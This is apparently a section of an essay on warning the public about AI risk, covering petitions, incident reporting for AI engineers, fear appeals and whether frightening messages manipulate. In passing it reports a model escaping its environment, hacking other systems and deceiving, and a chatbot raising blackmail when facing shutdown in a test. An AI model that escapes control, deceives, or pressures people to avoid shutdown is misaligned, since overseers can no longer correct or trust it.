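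Two smaller petitions on the website Resistbot offer at best a weak test of response efficacy. Both opened on 10 September and support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* explains how the bill would work and answers the objection that nobody can define superintelligence. It had 1,893 signatures later that month. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* opens with its writer's horror at the warnings and lists demands. It had 645. Resistbot lets supporters promote a petition by text message to potential signers, so the difference could be due entirely to promotion rather than wording.

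### Making bad news easier to report

An engineer who discovers a problem with a model needs a way to act on it, and may face consequences for doing so. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune saying that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective" to admit being worried. There is little published evidence on how workplace arrangements at AI companies affect what staff notice and report, but aviation and medicine have decades of experience with such arrangements.

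NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for America's aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send it confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and filed a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

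In the game with a hidden payment, some people preferred not to know because knowing would have given them an unwelcome duty. The aviation scheme partly reverses that incentive, because a pilot who notices her own mistake gains by reporting it. An AI company could copy this by promising not to discipline an engineer who promptly reports that she skipped a safety test. The aviation reports can't show how much safer the scheme has made flying, because pilots choose what to report and aviation improved in many other ways over the same decades.

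People don't always use the reporting channels they have. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the US health department's inspector general, estimated that hospitals' own systems captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often didn't think of these events as something to report, which resembles Exley and Kessler's finding that much ignorance comes from inattention. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with better leadership reported more medication errors, probably because nurses there felt safe admitting them. Similarly, an AI company may receive very few reports because its engineers are careful or because they are afraid to report problems.

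Sometimes the managers already know about the danger. The engineer Roger Boisjoly tried to stop the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart and killed its crew. He later said that he and his colleagues had been talking to the people with the power to stop the launch. An outside channel might have helped him, but another internal one would not have.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but a company can take frightening risks with AI without breaking any law. A 2025 California law partly fills this gap by protecting certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. It also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made a report on what the company has done about it. These updates may matter as much as the protection, because someone who reports a problem and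 hears nothing may decide that reporting is useless and stop looking for problems. Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation, lists legal protection for AI whistleblowers among its priorities, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Companies can also make staff look at risks by requiring a risk review before each release. The best evidence for this is that Exley and Kessler's participants avoided information much less often when they had to say whether they wanted it. Required checks in surgery have had mixed results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found that deaths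 went from 0.71% to 0.65% after 101 hospitals adopted checklists, a change that could be due to chance. The Ontario hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent, and their staff may also have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt. Staff could treat an AI release review the same way.

An outside evaluator can look for a model's risks even when the company is unwilling to, but it needs access to the model. Miller writes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did not get access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. In August 2025 PauseAI's British branch published an open letter of protest signed by more than 60 politicians. A couple of months later Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have planned to do so anyway, but if the letter helped, members of the public changed what its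 staff had to face.

### One warning, written three ways

Suppose a campaigner who believes the danger is real wants Americans to support the Sanders and Casar bill. The first version of her message describes only the threat.

> This summer the public learned that an AI model built by OpenAI had escaped its closed environment, hacked into other systems and used deception. Companies are racing to build far more capable models. One Anthropic researcher thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, including you and your family, in the next decade. Other experts think the danger is tiny.

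The second version keeps those sentences and adds a policy, with reasons it could work.

> A bill in Congress would create a new agency with independent experts and pause advanced AI development until safety standards are in place. A pause could work because only a few thousand people know how to do this research, and they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of complex machines. China would have to accept a similar limit.

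The third version keeps the threat and the first sentence about the bill, but replaces the reasons with a step.

Constituents can call their representative's office and say, "I live in the district, and I'd like you to co-sponsor H.R. 10538." The call takes about two minutes.

The table gives the finding behind each choice.

| Choice | Earlier finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with a real incident | Engagious's focus groups responded better to the incident than to quotations from executives | Other parts of the script changed too |
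| "You and your family" | Messages stressing severity and susceptibility had an effect of 0.39, against 0.23 for severity alone | Mostly health messages |
| Reasons a pause could work | Fear appeals that said the action works had an effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for the others | In most of them, readers could lower their own risk |
| The sentence about China | Some conservative men in the focus groups thought American rules pointless without China | A few small groups |
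| One short call | One-time actions had an effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for repeated ones | Different studies, which differ in other ways |
| Supplying the words, with no "you can do it" | Statements about self-efficacy made no clear difference | Only one study varied them alone |

The findings suggest that the second version would increase support for the bill the most and the third would produce the most calls. A campaign could combine the two, and some nearly do. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition page, puts the 10% figure, the bill and a request for the reader's name on one screen. To learn which part leads people to call, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to the three versions or to no message, and count calls.

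Telling readers that other experts disagree might weaken all three versions, since people in the first round of the AI Impacts poll often lowered their estimates when they also saw counterarguments. But leaving this out would mislead readers about the evidence.

### If the writer doubts that anything will work

None of the three versions claims that the reader's call will make a difference. Campaigners have a strong incentive to add that claim, because the best-supported advice in the research on frightening messages is to tell people that an action works, and doing so brings in more letters whether or not the claim is true.

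Campaigns tell readers that action can work. PauseAI assures them that steps such as writing a letter or going to a protest "have a real impact", but gives no evidence. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says of extinction that "we can prevent this risk" by prohibiting the technology. It also attributes ControlAI's support among British lawmakers partly to thousands of messages "from people like you". That would be literally true if subscribers' emails produced only 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures (4% to 8%), but most readers would probably imagine more.

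Exaggeration can also harm the campaign that uses it. If a campaign tells someone that letters work, and he writes one but gets a standard reply and sees no new law, he learns not to trust its claims and may start to doubt what it says about the danger. Suppose an exaggerated appeal gets 100 letters the first time and the number halves each time the campaign repeats it, while a candid appeal gets 60 every time. The exaggerated appeal is ahead after two rounds, 150 to 120, but behind after four, 188 to 240. The rate of decline is invented. A campaign that expects to need its supporters only once may decide to take the risk.

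A writer who is unsure can separate three claims that campaigns often combine. She may be fairly confident that a pause would reduce the danger if governments enforced it, doubt that they will agree to one, and think that a single letter raises the chance very slightly. She can say all of this and still ask for the letter, because a tiny chance of protecting everyone may be worth two minutes. Admitting her doubts may also weaken her appeal less than she fears, since even the frightening messages that cast doubt on the recommended action had a small positive effect on average, though most of them were about health.

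The choice is harder for a writer who thinks that nothing will work. She could still tell readers about the danger, since they may want to understand it or let it affect how they spend the next few years, and some may know of a remedy that she doesn't. She may also be wrong, and if everyone who saw no remedy kept quiet, fewer people would look for one. But her warning may cause distress that readers can't relieve, and avoiding information is easiest to defend when it can't change a decision.

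Doctors who treat people they can't cure learn to ask how much a patient wants to know before giving a prognosis. A writer can similarly let people decide whether to read an article by saying in the headline that it is about human extinction and offers no solution. People can't make that choice when an advertisement interrupts a video, so anyone who raises the subject with people who didn't choose it has a stronger duty to offer them something useful. A writer who believes she has nothing useful to offer should stick to formats that readers choose.

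### Is it manipulative to frighten people?

In an Anthropic test, a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, made a video about the test that flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a real detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. Many people who saw only the title would have got a more alarming idea of what happened than the experiment justified.

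A frightening message isn't necessarily manipulative. Someone whose house is on fire should be frightened, and telling her calmly would mislead her about the urgency. A message is manipulative if its writer is trying to cause more fear than they think the evidence warrants, or if it would stop working once readers knew how it was written. The three-version message would probably still work, since a campaigner could print the table beside it, but the title about murder might not.

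The objection is stronger when it concerns the remedy. De Hoog and colleagues argue that frightened people judge a recommended action less critically because they want a way out. If so, a frightening message could win support for a bad bill as easily as a good one. A writer who frightens people should therefore check the remedy more carefully than one who doesn't, and describe its drawbacks. None of the three versions describes any drawbacks yet. They should mention that a pause would delay whatever good advanced AI might do.

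Some opponents think the fear is dangerous. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a senior colleague blamed "doomers", and an online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. OpenAI has an interest in blaming its critics, and it's impossible to tell from one case what part the book played. Still, a person who is certain of catastrophe and sees no lawful way to prevent it is in a dangerous state of mind. That is a reason to state the uncertainty and to suggest something peaceful people can do.

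### Does an easy action bring false comfort?

Someone who signs a petition may feel that they have dealt with AI risk and stop thinking about it. The campaign has then helped them disengage, as the term is defined here.

The climate experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on whether small actions crowd out larger ones. Advice about personal changes did weaken people's commitment to voting and protesting, but a petition or letter about AI at least directs people towards collective action. Campaigns could test whether letter-writing crowds out larger actions by offering the letter tool to a random half of new subscribers immediately and to the rest two months later, then comparing how many in each half joined a protest or donated during those two months.

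If a standing donation lets someone sleep, that comfort is worth having, and the donation does the same good whether or not she worries. The comfort is false only if she overestimates what she has achieved. A campaign can correct such overestimates by telling people afterwards what their letters led to, including when they led to nothing. Some people will stop writing when they hear the results, so the campaign will get fewer letters than if it had said nothing.
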